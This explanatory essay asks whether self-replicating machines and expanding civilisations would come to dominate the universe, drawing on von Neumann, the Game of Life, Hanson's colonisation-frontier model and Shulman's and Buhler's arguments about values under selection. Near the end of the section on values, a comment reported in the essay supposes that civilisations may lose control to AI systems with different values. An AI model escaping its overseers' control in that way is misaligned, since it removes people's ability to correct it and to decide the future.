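# Would self-replicating systems dominate the long-run future of the universe, and can chaos let us predict it?

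## What it would mean for replicators to dominate the universe

A replicator is a system that produces more systems of its own kind and passes its distinguishing features on to them. Bacteria, oak trees and people are replicators, and machines might be too. In the Scientific American article *Go Forth and Replicate*, the computer scientists Moshe Sipper and James Reggia recall that a NASA team in 1980 proposed a lunar factory able to build more of itself from local materials. They also recall the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that a similar probe could colonise the entire galaxy. Such proposals rely on every copy being able to make more copies. As long as room and raw material last, eighty rounds of doubling turn one replicator into more than 10^24.

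Some people conclude from this arithmetic that the far future belongs to whatever copies itself and spreads best. Others reply that nobody can foresee the far future of a complicated world, since small differences at the start grow into large ones. Who is right depends largely on what "replicator" and "dominate" mean, and the everyday senses of both words are too loose to settle the question.

### A machine that builds itself

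The standard account of how a replicator can work comes from the mathematician John von Neumann's lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He began with the puzzle of how organisms make other organisms as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must hold a full description of its product as well as rules for assembling it, so a product should be simpler than its maker.

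Sipper and Reggia illustrate a related difficulty with the example of an architect who has to draw a perfect blueprint of the studio he works in. Because the blueprint is in the studio, it must include a smaller drawing of itself, which must include a still smaller one, and so on without end.

Von Neumann escaped the regress by using the description twice. He imagined a container in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in unlimited supply, such as girders, switches, contracting "muscles", and devices that weld and cut. These parts can form a chain, φ(X), that encodes in binary the steps for building any machine X. He then supposed three machines, A, B and C. The constructor A reads φ(X) and builds X from loose parts, using up the chain as it goes. The copier B turns φ(X) into two copies without interpreting it. The controller C first has B copy the description, then has A use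 up one copy to build X, and finally ties the remaining copy to X and releases the pair. Given φ(X), A + B + C therefore produces X + φ(X).

None of this is self-reproduction yet. That comes when one puts A + B + C itself in the place of X:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The offspring has a description and can repeat the process. The parent has lost its own description, but it keeps one if B makes three copies instead of two. Von Neumann defined A, B and C for any X before he let X stand for them, so the argument is not circular. In the architect's case, the blueprint includes a plan for a photocopier, and once the builders have finished the new studio, they copy the blueprint and leave the copy there. Living cells also read their DNA to build proteins and copy it for their daughter cells. Von Neumann distinguished between reading a description and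 copying it before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The scheme also allows inherited changes. If any further machine D is added to the complex, and the whole is described as φ(A + B + C + D), the offspring will make D as a by-product. A random fault in A, B or C usually stops the copying, and a fault in the part of the description that covers them usually leaves the next generation sterile. But a fault in the part that covers D gives offspring with a changed by-product D′, which they pass on to their own offspring.

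To work the idea out in full, von Neumann moved from floating parts to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state in steps, following one fixed rule that depends only on neighbouring cells. Each cell in his design had 29 possible states. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, puts the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells and dates the first computer implementation, a simplified one, to 1995. It also notes that the design ignores fuel and has no means of repair, so almost any outside damage would ruin it. Machines meant to fill a universe would need both a source of fuel and a way to repair themselves.

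Replicators can be far simpler than von Neumann's. In 1984 Christopher Langton dropped the requirement that the machine be able to build anything, rather than just itself, and got a self-replicating loop of 86 cells. Jason Lohn and Reggia later used an automated search to find rules under which small blocks of components copy themselves with no identifiable self-description. Von Neumann's scheme is therefore one especially powerful way to replicate, and it should not serve as the definition of a replicator.

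### Things that merely spread

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives a minimal condition for non-trivial self-replication in a cellular automaton. A bounded pattern must keep changing for at least two steps and give rise to arbitrarily many copies, each of which goes through the same sequence of changes. The paper motivates this condition with the example of red dye, which spreads until it colours a whole glass of water, though nobody would call it an organism. Von Neumann worried that growing crystals reproduce themselves under any naive definition, so he required inheritable mutation as well as the making of another like the original.

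Inheritance is the better test for this question because selection can't happen without it. A fire can light other fires, but it fails this test because how hot and fast each new one burns depends on its fuel and the wind, and hardly at all on whether a match or lightning started the first. An ordinary crystal also fails, because each new layer repeats the only arrangement the substance allows.

Suppose a crystal has a defect, such as a misplaced layer, that it reproduces as it grows. If the crystal breaks and its fragments seed new crystals with the same defect, it meets von Neumann's requirement. It should then probably be called a replicator, though a poor one with few possible variations. A crystal that grew without breaking would be harder to classify, because it is unclear what would count as a second crystal.

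A virus has a description but no constructor, and it multiplies only by taking over the machinery of a cell. If that dependence disqualified it as a replicator, it would also disqualify von Neumann's automaton, which needs a supply of ready-made girders and switches, and animals, which need food that other organisms have made. Von Neumann insisted that one cannot judge an automaton apart from the surroundings in which it operates. By that standard, a virus is a replicator when it is among cells but not when it is on bare rock. This matters for cosmic forecasts because most of the universe is more like bare rock than like a population of cells.

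### What selection needs

Selection is a change in which variants are common, caused by some variants leaving more descendants or spreading further than others. *The Units of Selection* (1970), by the biologist Lewontin, reduces Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment, and parents' contributions to later generations correlate with those of their offspring. In 1985 Lewontin called these conditions both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes that version in *Evolution and Natural Selection* and takes it to mean that if the three principles hold, we should expect change. Whether they hold for probes spread over a galaxy, for example, is a separate question.

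Replicators can have variation and inheritance without undergoing selection. Martin Gardner's chapters on cellular automata, which begin with *The Game of Life, Part I*, describe an example that Edward Fredkin found around 1960. Each cell is on or off, and it is on at the next step exactly when an odd number of its four orthogonal neighbours are on now. After some number of steps that is a power of two, any starting pattern disappears and leaves four copies of itself around the place where it was. An altered pattern also copies itself, so there is variation with perfect inheritance. But all patterns spread at the same pace and pass through one another, so no variant ever displaces another.

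If variants reproduce at different rates, even a small difference is enough for the faster one to overtake the others. A variant that starts with one-millionth as many members as its rivals and grows 1 percent faster per generation matches their number after about 1,390 generations. In a population that is spreading through space, a variant can also gain by moving faster, because it reaches unoccupied territory first.

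Biologists and philosophers disagree about how exact the copying must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Richard Dawkins held that evolution by natural selection requires replicators, whereas other accounts require only reproduction, in which offspring resemble their parents without duplicating them. Reproduction is enough for a forecast about the far future, provided that a lineage (a replicator and all its descendants) keeps whatever feature gave it the advantage.

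A universe full of replicators could be dull, because selection does not guarantee progress beyond adaptation. *From Idea to Reality* recounts the earliest artificial-evolution experiments, in which Nils Aall Barricelli let whole numbers copy themselves along a strip of squares and turned them into different numbers when they collided. The population adapted and then settled down. Barricelli complained that the numbers would never become anything more complex than numbers, however many mutations occurred.

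### Four ways to dominate

Replicators dominate a world if they hold or shape most of it in the long run, which can be defined in four ways. The first three use a fraction f(t) that could in principle be measured at time t: the fraction of space where replicators are present, the fraction of usable energy and matter they hold, or the fraction of all existing replicators that belong to a given kind. In these senses, domination means that f(t) rises above one half and stays there. In the fourth sense, a kind of replicator dominates if it determines the world's large-scale arrangement, meaning that the world's layout, seen from far off, would have been different without it.

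Which organisms dominate Earth depends on the measure. Bacteria are by far the most numerous, with trillions in a single human body. They also occupy a larger volume than humans, since they live throughout the sea and soil and in rock deep underground. Plants make up most living matter and take in most of the sunlight that life captures. Humans are few and have little total mass by comparison, but they decide which forests become fields and which rivers fill reservoirs. The organisms that most reshape their surroundings have also changed over time. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, a larger change than building any city.

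A single lineage can also dominate in one sense but not in another. If Tipler's probes left one small machine at every star, the lineage would be present throughout the galaxy but would use almost none of its starlight. *Self-Replicating Structures* (Reggia, Lohn and Chou, 1998) describes colonies that grow from one self-replicating loop. After several generations, only the loops around the edge still copy themselves. Such a colony may dominate by volume even though most of it has stopped replicating.

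Claims that replicators will dominate also differ in which replicators they mean. Replicators as a class could hold most of the universe even if no single lineage ever held more than a small fraction of it. A stronger claim is that aggressive replicators will win, meaning those that spread fast and take territory or resources from whatever they meet. A still stronger claim is that one particular lineage will win.

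### A world with known physics

Nobody can run the universe forward to see what fills it. Cellular automata offer a substitute, and the best known of them is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970 as a simplification of von Neumann's ideas. It has no players. On an infinite grid of square cells, each cell is either live (on) or dead (off), and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life* gives the rule in four clauses, which apply to every cell at the same moment:

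1. A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours dies.
2. A live cell with more than three live neighbours dies.
3. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
4. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life.

Enthusiasts abbreviate this to B3/S23, for birth on three and survival on two or three. Three small objects turn up constantly:

```
block     blinker     glider

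##        ###         .#.
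##                    ..#
                      ###
```

In the block, each live cell has three live neighbours and survives, and no cell outside has more than two, so nothing changes. In the blinker, the two end cells have one live neighbour each and die, while the dead cells above and below the middle have three and come to life. The row becomes a column, then a row again at the next step. The glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. It is not a replicator, although Gardner loosely calls this self-replication, because the old glider is gone when the new one appears and the number of gliders never rises. Most starting patterns settle into ash (scattered still and oscillating debris), often after releasing a few gliders that travel away for ever.

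Such worlds appeal to theorists because, as von Neumann put it, we know them completely, having made them ourselves. The rule is all the physics there is. We can therefore test claims about the long run, though this takes a lot of computation, since often the only way to learn what a pattern will do is to run it. The drawback of this simplicity is that Life has no conserved energy or matter, so domination of resources has no direct counterpart there. Domination in Life can only be defined by volume, copies or arrangement.

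A rich set of rules does not ensure that replicators are possible. Cotler and colleagues constructed an automaton that can carry out any computation but cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication. Life has a stronger property, the ability to imitate any other two-dimensional cellular automaton, and their results imply that replicators can exist in it. This does not mean that replicators would arise unaided or take over. Whether they would is a small-scale version of the question about the universe. According to hearsay from a commenter on the blog of mmcirvin (2011), Bill Gosper, whose team found the first Life pattern known to grow without limit, expected evolving replicators to dominate the far future of large enough random fields. The commenter could not follow the reasoning and had the opposite intuition.

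### The two claims

The case for domination starts from von Neumann's remark that if a single organism ever appears by accident, there will be many, "at least if the milieu is reasonable". Selection then favours the variants that spread fastest or best withstand damage. So given enough time and room, these replicators will come to hold most of the universe, and we can know this without knowing the details of how replication began.

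The case against prediction rests on chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Gardner reports that in the Game of Life, a seven-cell pattern in the shape of an H dies out on the sixth step, but with one cell moved it runs for 173 steps and leaves thirteen separate objects. The blog Do the Math cites similar examples to question whether anyone could predict the future of the real universe if a world whose physics fits in four lines behaves like this.

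## Why the fastest spreaders should hold the frontier

Selection could favour many kinds of replicator, but the most developed version of the case for domination is about speed. It concerns probes or settlers that spread from star to star, and it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines that travel between stars and copy themselves on arrival are possible.
2. Their lineages differ in how they spread, and descendants inherit the differences.
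3. Nobody enforces ownership of empty places, so whoever lands first takes them.
4. The spreading goes on long enough for small differences to add up.
5. Therefore the frontier, the moving outer edge of the region reached so far, ends up in the hands of whatever moves outward fastest.

The argument assumes that lineages would vary enough, compete for long enough and fail to coordinate, and each assumption is open to doubt. Even if every premise is true, it follows only that the fastest spreaders would hold the frontier. To conclude that they would dominate, we must also assume that they would keep what lies behind it.

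### Whether the probes are possible

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate the resources needed to send self-copying probes to every galaxy the probes could ever reach. The two researchers, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, consider any technique that known physics permits and that people could plausibly develop. They assume that humans will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and to automate any task they can do themselves.

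Their replicator weighs 30 grams. Such a light replicator may be possible, since the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into oaks that use sunlight to make more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tons, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would need 500 years to copy itself. The probe carries the replicator and a rocket for braking. It needs no fuel to accelerate outward because a fixed launcher at home, such as a long electromagnetic gun, supplies the speed.

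A Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and generators around the Sun, powers the launcher. Armstrong and Sandberg would build it from the planet Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power mining, which supplies metal for more solar collectors, which power more mining. If it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors, Mercury is gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The table shows how long the launches would then use the swarm's whole output, where c is the speed of light.

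| Braking rocket | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each | Time, 30-gram replicator | Time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.50c | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.80c | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Slower probes reach fewer galaxies because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and the most distant galaxies recede too quickly for a slow probe ever to arrive.

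Armstrong and Sandberg point out that two of their inputs, the efficiency of the rockets and the density of dust, are fragile. At 0.99c, a dust grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade, and the number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with the density of such grains. With their figure for the dust between galaxies, the longest journeys need about 31 probes, which they round up to 40. If the dust were ten times denser, the same formula would give 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion probes per galaxy. They accept that travel beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would then become problematic.

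The larger gap is that nobody has built the replicator. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the space roboticist Ellery describes self-replication as a near-term capability for humanity. His group has carried out some of the steps. It has extracted aluminium from imitation lunar soil and printed it into working hardware, according to *Cosmic Clue*, a blog article about his work. But a machine that can make its own metal parts still needs circuits, motors and sensors. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating "living" machines for lunar settlement* suggests that these might at first come from Earth, as "vitamins". That may be sensible on the Moon, but a probe at another star would be too far away to be supplied from Earth.

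A self-replicating probe has to make every part, and also every tool and purified material that goes into making the parts. Marinko (2026), in *What the Comments Taught Me*, calls this the problem of process-chain closure. Von Neumann's automaton didn't face it because its parts were ready-made. In the article that began the discussion, Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), Marinko adds that materials degrade. Tin grows whiskers, metal surfaces weld together in a vacuum, and the repair systems age along with everything else. He agrees that physics does not forbid such a probe, but questions whether it could find enough usable energy at each stop to rebuild the whole chain before it wore out.

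Living cells copy themselves from simple chemicals, so self-copying machines are probably possible in some form. Nobody has come close to testing whether one could copy itself on a bare asteroid after a flight of thousands or millions of years.

### From doubling to a race

Suppose the probes work, and their number starts at one and doubles every 100 years. After 10,000 years there would be 2^100 of them, or about 10^30. None could have travelled more than 10,000 light years. The Milky Way is much larger than that and has about 2.5 × 10^11 stars. Even if the probes could use all of those stars, there would be about five billion billion probes per star.

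*Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts a similar calculation by Carl Sagan and William Newman. They found that a single probe whose descendants multiplied exponentially could turn the mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within 2 million years. They concluded that any species clever enough to build such a probe would see the danger and refrain. The arithmetic also supports the conclusion that the doubling has to stop even if no species refrains.

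What replaces it is growth at the pace of the frontier. If the frontier moves outward at speed w and there are n usable places in each unit of volume, the number of occupied places at time t can be no more than

```
n × (4/3) × π × (w × t)³
```

When the time doubles, exponential growth squares the number of copies, but under this limit the number grows only eightfold. A population that fills all the space it can reach must age by 26 percent to double. That takes 2,600 years for a population 10,000 years old and 260 million years for one a billion years old.

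Once growth is limited in this way, a lineage gains nothing by copying itself faster unless this also moves its frontier faster. The volume grows with the cube of the frontier's speed, w, and the accelerating expansion of the universe makes the advantage of speed even larger. In Armstrong and Sandberg's table, probes at 0.99c can reach 36 times as many galaxies as probes at 0.50c, though they travel only about twice as fast.

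Much smaller differences are enough to separate two lineages. If two frontiers leave the same star together, one at 0.50c and the other at 0.51c, then after a billion years they are at 500 million and 510 million light years, ignoring the expansion of space. The gap is about four times the distance from here to the Andromeda galaxy. Only the faster lineage has reached the outermost shell, which is about 6 percent of the total volume. But the faster lineage gains a light year on its rival every century, so after the first few hundred years it also gets to nearly every star inside that shell first. If the first to arrive keeps the star, the slower lineage gets almost none of them.

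A slower lineage can hold the frontier for a long time if it starts first. A frontier moving at 0.50c with a million-year head start stays ahead for 50 million years. A faster lineage coming up behind it finds every star already occupied, so it may have nowhere to stop and build. Speed therefore mainly helps variants that arise at or near the frontier.

Relativity also prevents probes from flying faster than light, and Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, argue that the thin matter and background radiation in space make the maximum speed lower still. Even if everybody's probes flew at that maximum, some frontiers could advance faster than others, because stopping to make new probes slows a frontier down. In an example from *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012), probes travel at 0.01c, fly 100 light years at a time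 and spend 1,000 years at each stop making new probes. Each hop takes 10,000 years and each stop adds 1,000, so the frontier advances at 10/11 of the probes' speed.

With faster probes the stops matter much more. At 0.50c the same hop takes only 200 years, and the frontier moves at one-sixth of the probes' speed, about 0.083c. Raising the probes' speed to 0.99c would speed up the frontier by only 9 percent, while halving the time at each stop would speed it up by 71 percent. A lineage could also make longer hops and stop less often, but it would lose more probes on the way. The lineage that best balances probe speed, stop time, hop length and losses would hold the frontier.

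### Hanson's leading edge

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what that balance would look like. In the model of Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows a colony there, and the colony sends out more seeds. One equation carries most of the argument:

```
G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)
```

- G is the average number of living seeds that one colony delivers to the next region.
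- x is the distance a seed flies between oases.
- T is the time from the landing of one generation to the landing of the next.
- v is the speed of a seed, so x/v is the flight time, and T − x/v is the time the colony has to grow before it launches.
- R is the amount of resources that a colony has for making seeds after growing for that long, once it has paid for its launching equipment. The brackets mean that R depends on the time, not that one multiplies the two.
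- C is the cost of each seed, which depends on its speed and on its hardness (how well it survives the flight).
- A is the number of seeds that a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive. It rises with distance.

Dividing R by C gives the number of seeds launched, and dividing that number by A gives the number that arrive. At the edge almost every oasis is empty, so each arrival founds a colony.

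A lineage that flies a distance x every T years advances at an average speed of x/T. Hanson claims that at a stable leading edge, x/T is as large as it can be without G falling below 1. He proves this by considering what would happen if G were greater than 1. Suppose that a colony doubles its resources every 20 years and launches a million seeds, of which ten survive. If it had launched 60 years sooner, it would have had one-eighth of the resources and sent 125,000 seeds, of which 1.25 would survive on average. A lineage that always launched this early would have fewer descendants per generation, but its numbers would still grow, and each generation would be 60 years shorter. It would eventually get ahead in large numbers, so the original leading edge was not stable.

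By the same reasoning, the hasty lineage can be overtaken by one that launches sooner still. This stops when colonies launch at about 66 years, because at that point, on average, exactly one seed from each colony survives to found another. A lineage that launched any earlier would average fewer than one and die out. The replicators at the frontier therefore do not increase in number, because competition has favored faster spread until no surplus offspring remain.

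With an average of exactly one, chance alone will eventually end any single line of descent. The edge presumably survives because colonies slightly further back keep sending seeds forward, and some of those seeds happen to succeed.

Because so many seeds die in flight, colonies benefit from making them tougher. Hanson considers the case in which the same fraction of the surviving seeds dies in each light year. The number of seeds a colony must launch to land one then grows exponentially with distance, and halving the loss rate reduces that number to its square root. If a colony must launch a trillion plain seeds to land one, it needs only a million seeds with half the loss rate, or a thousand with a quarter of it. Since each of these fleets lands one seed, a colony at the edge could use a million times as many resources on each seed with half the loss rate, and a billion times as many on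 each seed with a quarter. The race for speed therefore favors hardness, a form of robustness, because only seeds that survive can advance the frontier.

### What the frontier leaves behind

Most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind the edge, so Hanson also considers the colonists who fall back through bad luck or slow flights. He assumes they keep their ancestors' preferences. In his model, each generation drifts further behind, stays longer at its oasis before launching, and cares less about getting closer to the edge. As empty oases run short, colonists put more resources into finding out which ones are free and settle for poorer ones, though some oases are still never colonised.

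If an oasis's main launch has used up what made the place grow quickly, those who remain do best to leave as soon as they can. They have no use for projects that are slow to yield returns, such as collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. He offers this as a reason a colonisation wave might have passed our region without our noticing. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that matter around each star intercepted less than 1 percent of its light, which is puzzling if we expect colonists to use everything they find.

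This result counts against the claim that replicators will dominate. In Hanson's model, the fastest lineages win the frontier but move on from most of the space they reach, leaving very few of their members there and most of its energy and matter unused. So they would not occupy most of the space or use most of the resources. They might still dominate in how matter is arranged, since everything that supports rapid growth would be gone wherever they had been.

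Something slower could then move in and live on the trunks. Hanson calls this possibility perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis. A second wave from the same source at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed would reach less than half the volume (0.79 cubed is 0.49), and he thinks it may be possible to ignore such a wave. But a wave at 90 percent of the speed would reach 73 percent of the volume. If it stayed and used what it found, its members would hold far more than the pioneers ever did.

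Hanson is open about how much he assumes:

- Colonists' values vary or can change, and colonies are free to act on them.
- Different colonisation waves start far enough apart for selection to shape each frontier before they collide.
- The first seed to land at an oasis gets it, and the cost of defending an oasis never varies.
- Light speed limits travel, and technology has stopped improving.
- Oases are alike (he later relaxes this), the space between them is uniform, and seeds fly much further than the distance between neighbouring oases.
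- A seed gets one attempt at landing, with imperfect knowledge of which oases are taken.
- Colonists are neutral about risk and share the same preferences and technology.

The last item seems to contradict the first only because the equations describe the frontier after selection has finished, when only one kind of colonist is left there.

Hanson argues that it is hard to see how anyone could enforce ownership against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) strengthens his argument. It calculates that if a civilisation expands at more than 0.26c, most of the volume it eventually occupies can never send a signal to the home galaxy. The home government would never learn of a theft there, so it could not punish it. However, it could still send enforcers with the first wave. Separately,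 Armstrong and Sandberg object that probes launched straight at distant galaxies would go through too few generations for selection to have much effect.

### From behaviour to values

Hanson's colonists hurry because selection has left only those who value keeping up. Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, turns this into a general claim about values. Some values are more conducive to expansion than others, so, other things being equal, we should expect them to be more common among whoever ends up with the most territory. Agents who want to spread for its own sake will probably colonise more than agents who dislike causing "space pollution", for example. ("Grabby" is also the word that Hanson and colleagues chose for expanding civilisations in a 2021 model.)

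Buhler expects selection among groups within one civilisation to be far stronger than selection among separate civilisations, unless a civilisation fixes its values early on. One reason may be that a small difference in speed matters more within a civilisation. If two lineages leave the same star at 0.50c and 0.51c, the faster one arrives first nearly everywhere. But if two civilisations start far apart and expand towards each other at those speeds, the faster one gets only 50.5 percent of the distance between them.

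Buhler thinks the thesis is trivially true but that its strength is an open question. His most serious concern is that people with quite different aims might expand equally fast. Anyone who wants a lot of anything, including happy lives, has a reason to claim territory now and pursue the aim later. He cites Carl Shulman's argument that agents who want to fill the universe with flourishing people would be nearly as expansionist as "locusts" who want only to expand. If that is right, the agents who win the universe by spreading fastest could have almost any values.

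This is a good objection, but in Hanson's model each colony at the leading edge has just enough resources for one surviving seed, so colonists there can't devote any to other aims without falling behind. They would have to postpone those aims for as long as they stayed at the front, and pass them down intact through every generation. Values might survive a million years without anyone acting on them, particularly in machines that copy their instructions exactly, but it isn't obvious that they would.

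One reader raised a further objection in the comments, that the outcome depends on how fast colonisation can get. If very efficient propulsion exists, perhaps using small black holes, even a slightly grabby civilisation would spread at close to the speed of light, and a much grabbier one could hardly go much faster. This objection applies well to competition among civilisations, but less to competition within one, where groups with equally fast ships could still differ in how long they stop to build.

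Another commenter guessed that selection among civilisations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. The commenter thought that the people now competing to control advanced AI seem grabbier than average, but not drastically so, and that strong selection would need many diverse agents competing over a long period. Buhler replied that the race for space has not started, so its effects should not be visible yet. He imagined "pure grabbers" alongside "safe grabbers", who expand only in ways they consider safe. If the two groups race separately, the pure grabbers should win. If the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers to restrain them, they slow the project down, and the group gradually drops them or changes their minds. Buhler explains how selection could become strong, but he assumes that the race would be long and that no one could stop it.

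Will Aldred suggested that the transition from biological to artificial intelligence could undo some of the selection already carried out by biological and cultural evolution, if civilisations often lose control to AI systems with different values. This would change which systems compete to spread, but the fastest would still pull ahead. Another comment was that if there is only one route to the most advanced technology, and it includes a step that some values forbid, such as creating minds that suffer, civilisations with those values will be overtaken by others willing to take it. If there are many routes, they can avoid that step. Nobody knows how many routes there are, so nobody can yet say how much competition would narrow the range of values.

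## Whether copying, control and time leave room for selection

Selection favours the fastest-spreading lineages only if lineages differ, pass on their differences and compete for long enough. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future, questioned all three conditions on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would compete almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they can spread at close to the maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and start creating happy people afterwards.

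### What a second aim costs

A self-replicating interstellar probe needs an AI system to run it, along with star charts and a technical library. Shulman guessed that these might take up many exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and that instructions to produce happy lives later might add a billionth to that. Engines, factories and shielding would probably weigh far more than the memory, so the extra instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would make a bigger difference.

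Shulman did not derive these figures, but they leave a fair margin for error. If the two home stars are 10 light years apart, each civilisation starts up to 10 light years closer to the stars on its own side. The Locusts take everything only if their lead exceeds that head start. Over 10 billion light years, this requires a slowdown of about one part in a billion, a thousand times Shulman's figure.

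One commenter, evidently Robin Hanson (Shulman thanks "Robin"), agreed that patient colonists could do this but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. They would have to compete as hard as everyone else and use an oasis for their own purposes only after it had fallen far behind the frontier. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

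### How far anyone can get

If unclaimed stars stretched forever in every direction, any handicap would eventually be decisive. Over a trillion trillion light years, expanding a trillionth more slowly would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light years behind the Locusts, who would have surrounded them long before then.

The real universe doesn't allow such a long race, because its expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach. To see why, imagine a map of the galaxies as they are today, which stretches along with space. If space grows at a constant percentage rate H, all distances on the map are e^(Ht) times larger after a time t. A frontier that moves at speed v past the galaxies around it therefore covers less of the map each year, and its progress over all time adds up to a finite distance:

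```
∫ v · e^(−Ht) dt, from t = 0 to infinity  =  v / H
```

Cosmologists expect the expansion rate, H, to settle at a value for which 1/H is about 17 billion years. Light that leaves now can therefore reach only galaxies currently within about 17 billion light years, or slightly less because H is a little higher today. A frontier moving at half the speed of light gets half as far. A lineage slower than its rival by a trillionth ends up less than a fiftieth of a light year behind, however long they travel.

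Expansion also limits the number of generations, which matters more for selection than the number of years. If the frontier hops from galaxy to galaxy, 3 million light years at a time, it makes fewer than 6,000 hops. A variant that starts with a millionth of its rivals' numbers can still catch up with them if it grows 1 percent faster per generation. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, it needs about 13,800 generations, more than the hops allow. Shorter hops inside each galaxy would add generations, while direct flights from home, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, would leave very few. The limit on reachable galaxies therefore rules out selection for very small advantages, but variants with large ones could still come to dominate.

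### When it pays to burn resources for speed

Hanson's frontier colonists use up whatever helps them move faster. Shulman suggested that they might take whole solar systems apart to build many-stage rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier. They might also dismantle clusters of galaxies to make telescopes, and use these to advise the colonists at the front on how to go a trillionth faster for a short while.

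Whether such a gamble makes sense depends on how much unclaimed space is left. If a lineage burns one star system for a 1 in 10 trillion chance of success, it gains on average only if success would bring it more than 10 trillion systems it would otherwise have lost, or about forty galaxies the size of the Milky Way. Early on, when billions of galaxies are still empty, the Eudaimonians would take the bet too, since it would eventually allow more happy lives. Near the end, too little is left to win, so they would have no reason to burn the last oases, and they could stop wasting resources well before then.

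The Locusts would keep burning resources, so the two civilisations could hold similar volumes of space but end up with very different amounts of usable matter and energy. Another commenter doubted that the Eudaimonians could keep theirs. If defending an oasis takes a lot of resources, the commenter argued, settlers have to put everything into weapons to survive, and selection starts again behind the frontier. Shulman replied that interstellar distances greatly help defenders, and that even if the threat of attack ruled out plans that take trillions of years, the settlers could use their resources quickly.

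### Copying almost without mutation

Selection can also run out of variation. Living things make copying mistakes in every generation, and a few of them are improvements. Shulman argued that digital storage makes meaningful mutations many orders of magnitude rarer, because a machine can compare spare copies and correct the differences.

Suppose that a probe keeps three copies of its instructions, and that each copy has a probability p of one in a million of being wrong at any given bit, independently of the others. The probe goes by the majority. It then gets the bit wrong only if at least two copies are wrong:

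```
3p²(1 − p) + p³  ≈  3p²  =  3 × 10⁻¹²
```

Three copies are not enough for a probe with an exabyte of instructions, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, since about 24 million bits would still come out wrong. Five copies would leave about 80 wrong bits. With seven, about one in every 3,600 complete sets of instructions would contain a wrong bit. Each extra pair of copies adds to the memory the probe must carry, but cuts the errors by a factor of about 300,000.

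The probe also has to keep checking for errors during the flight. Suppose it carries three copies of its data, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year. If the probe compares the copies every year and resets each bit to the majority value, the chance of losing a given bit over 10,000 years is about 3 in 100 million. If it waits until the end of the journey to compare them, each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong at that bit, and the chance of losing the bit is about 3 in 10,000.

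All these figures depend on errors in different copies being independent. A flaw in the circuit that counts the votes, or a burst of radiation, can damage the same bit in every copy. Even if this happens to only one bit in a billion, it causes over 300 times as many errors as a three-way vote leaves when errors are independent.

Accurate copying doesn't remove the differences lineages started with, and selection can still act on them. It also doesn't prevent deliberate changes. A probe that can work out how to build a factory on an unfamiliar asteroid may also be able to redesign its descendants, and an error-correcting code will preserve the new design as faithfully as the old one.

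### When errors accumulate

Biologists call the accuracy below which a lineage can no longer keep its inherited instructions the error threshold. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived it in 1971 for molecules that copy themselves. Suppose that a molecule has L symbols and that each has a probability u of being miscopied. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − u)^L. If the original version makes σ times as many copies as its mutants do, it lasts only if

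```
σ · (1 − u)^L > 1,    or roughly    u < ln(σ) / L
```

Above that error rate, the mutants outnumber the original even though it is better at reproducing. Longer instructions need more accurate copying. For a billion bits and a 1 percent reproductive advantage, the error rate must be below about 1 in 100 billion. A single copy with one error per million bits is far too inaccurate, but the three-way vote is accurate enough.

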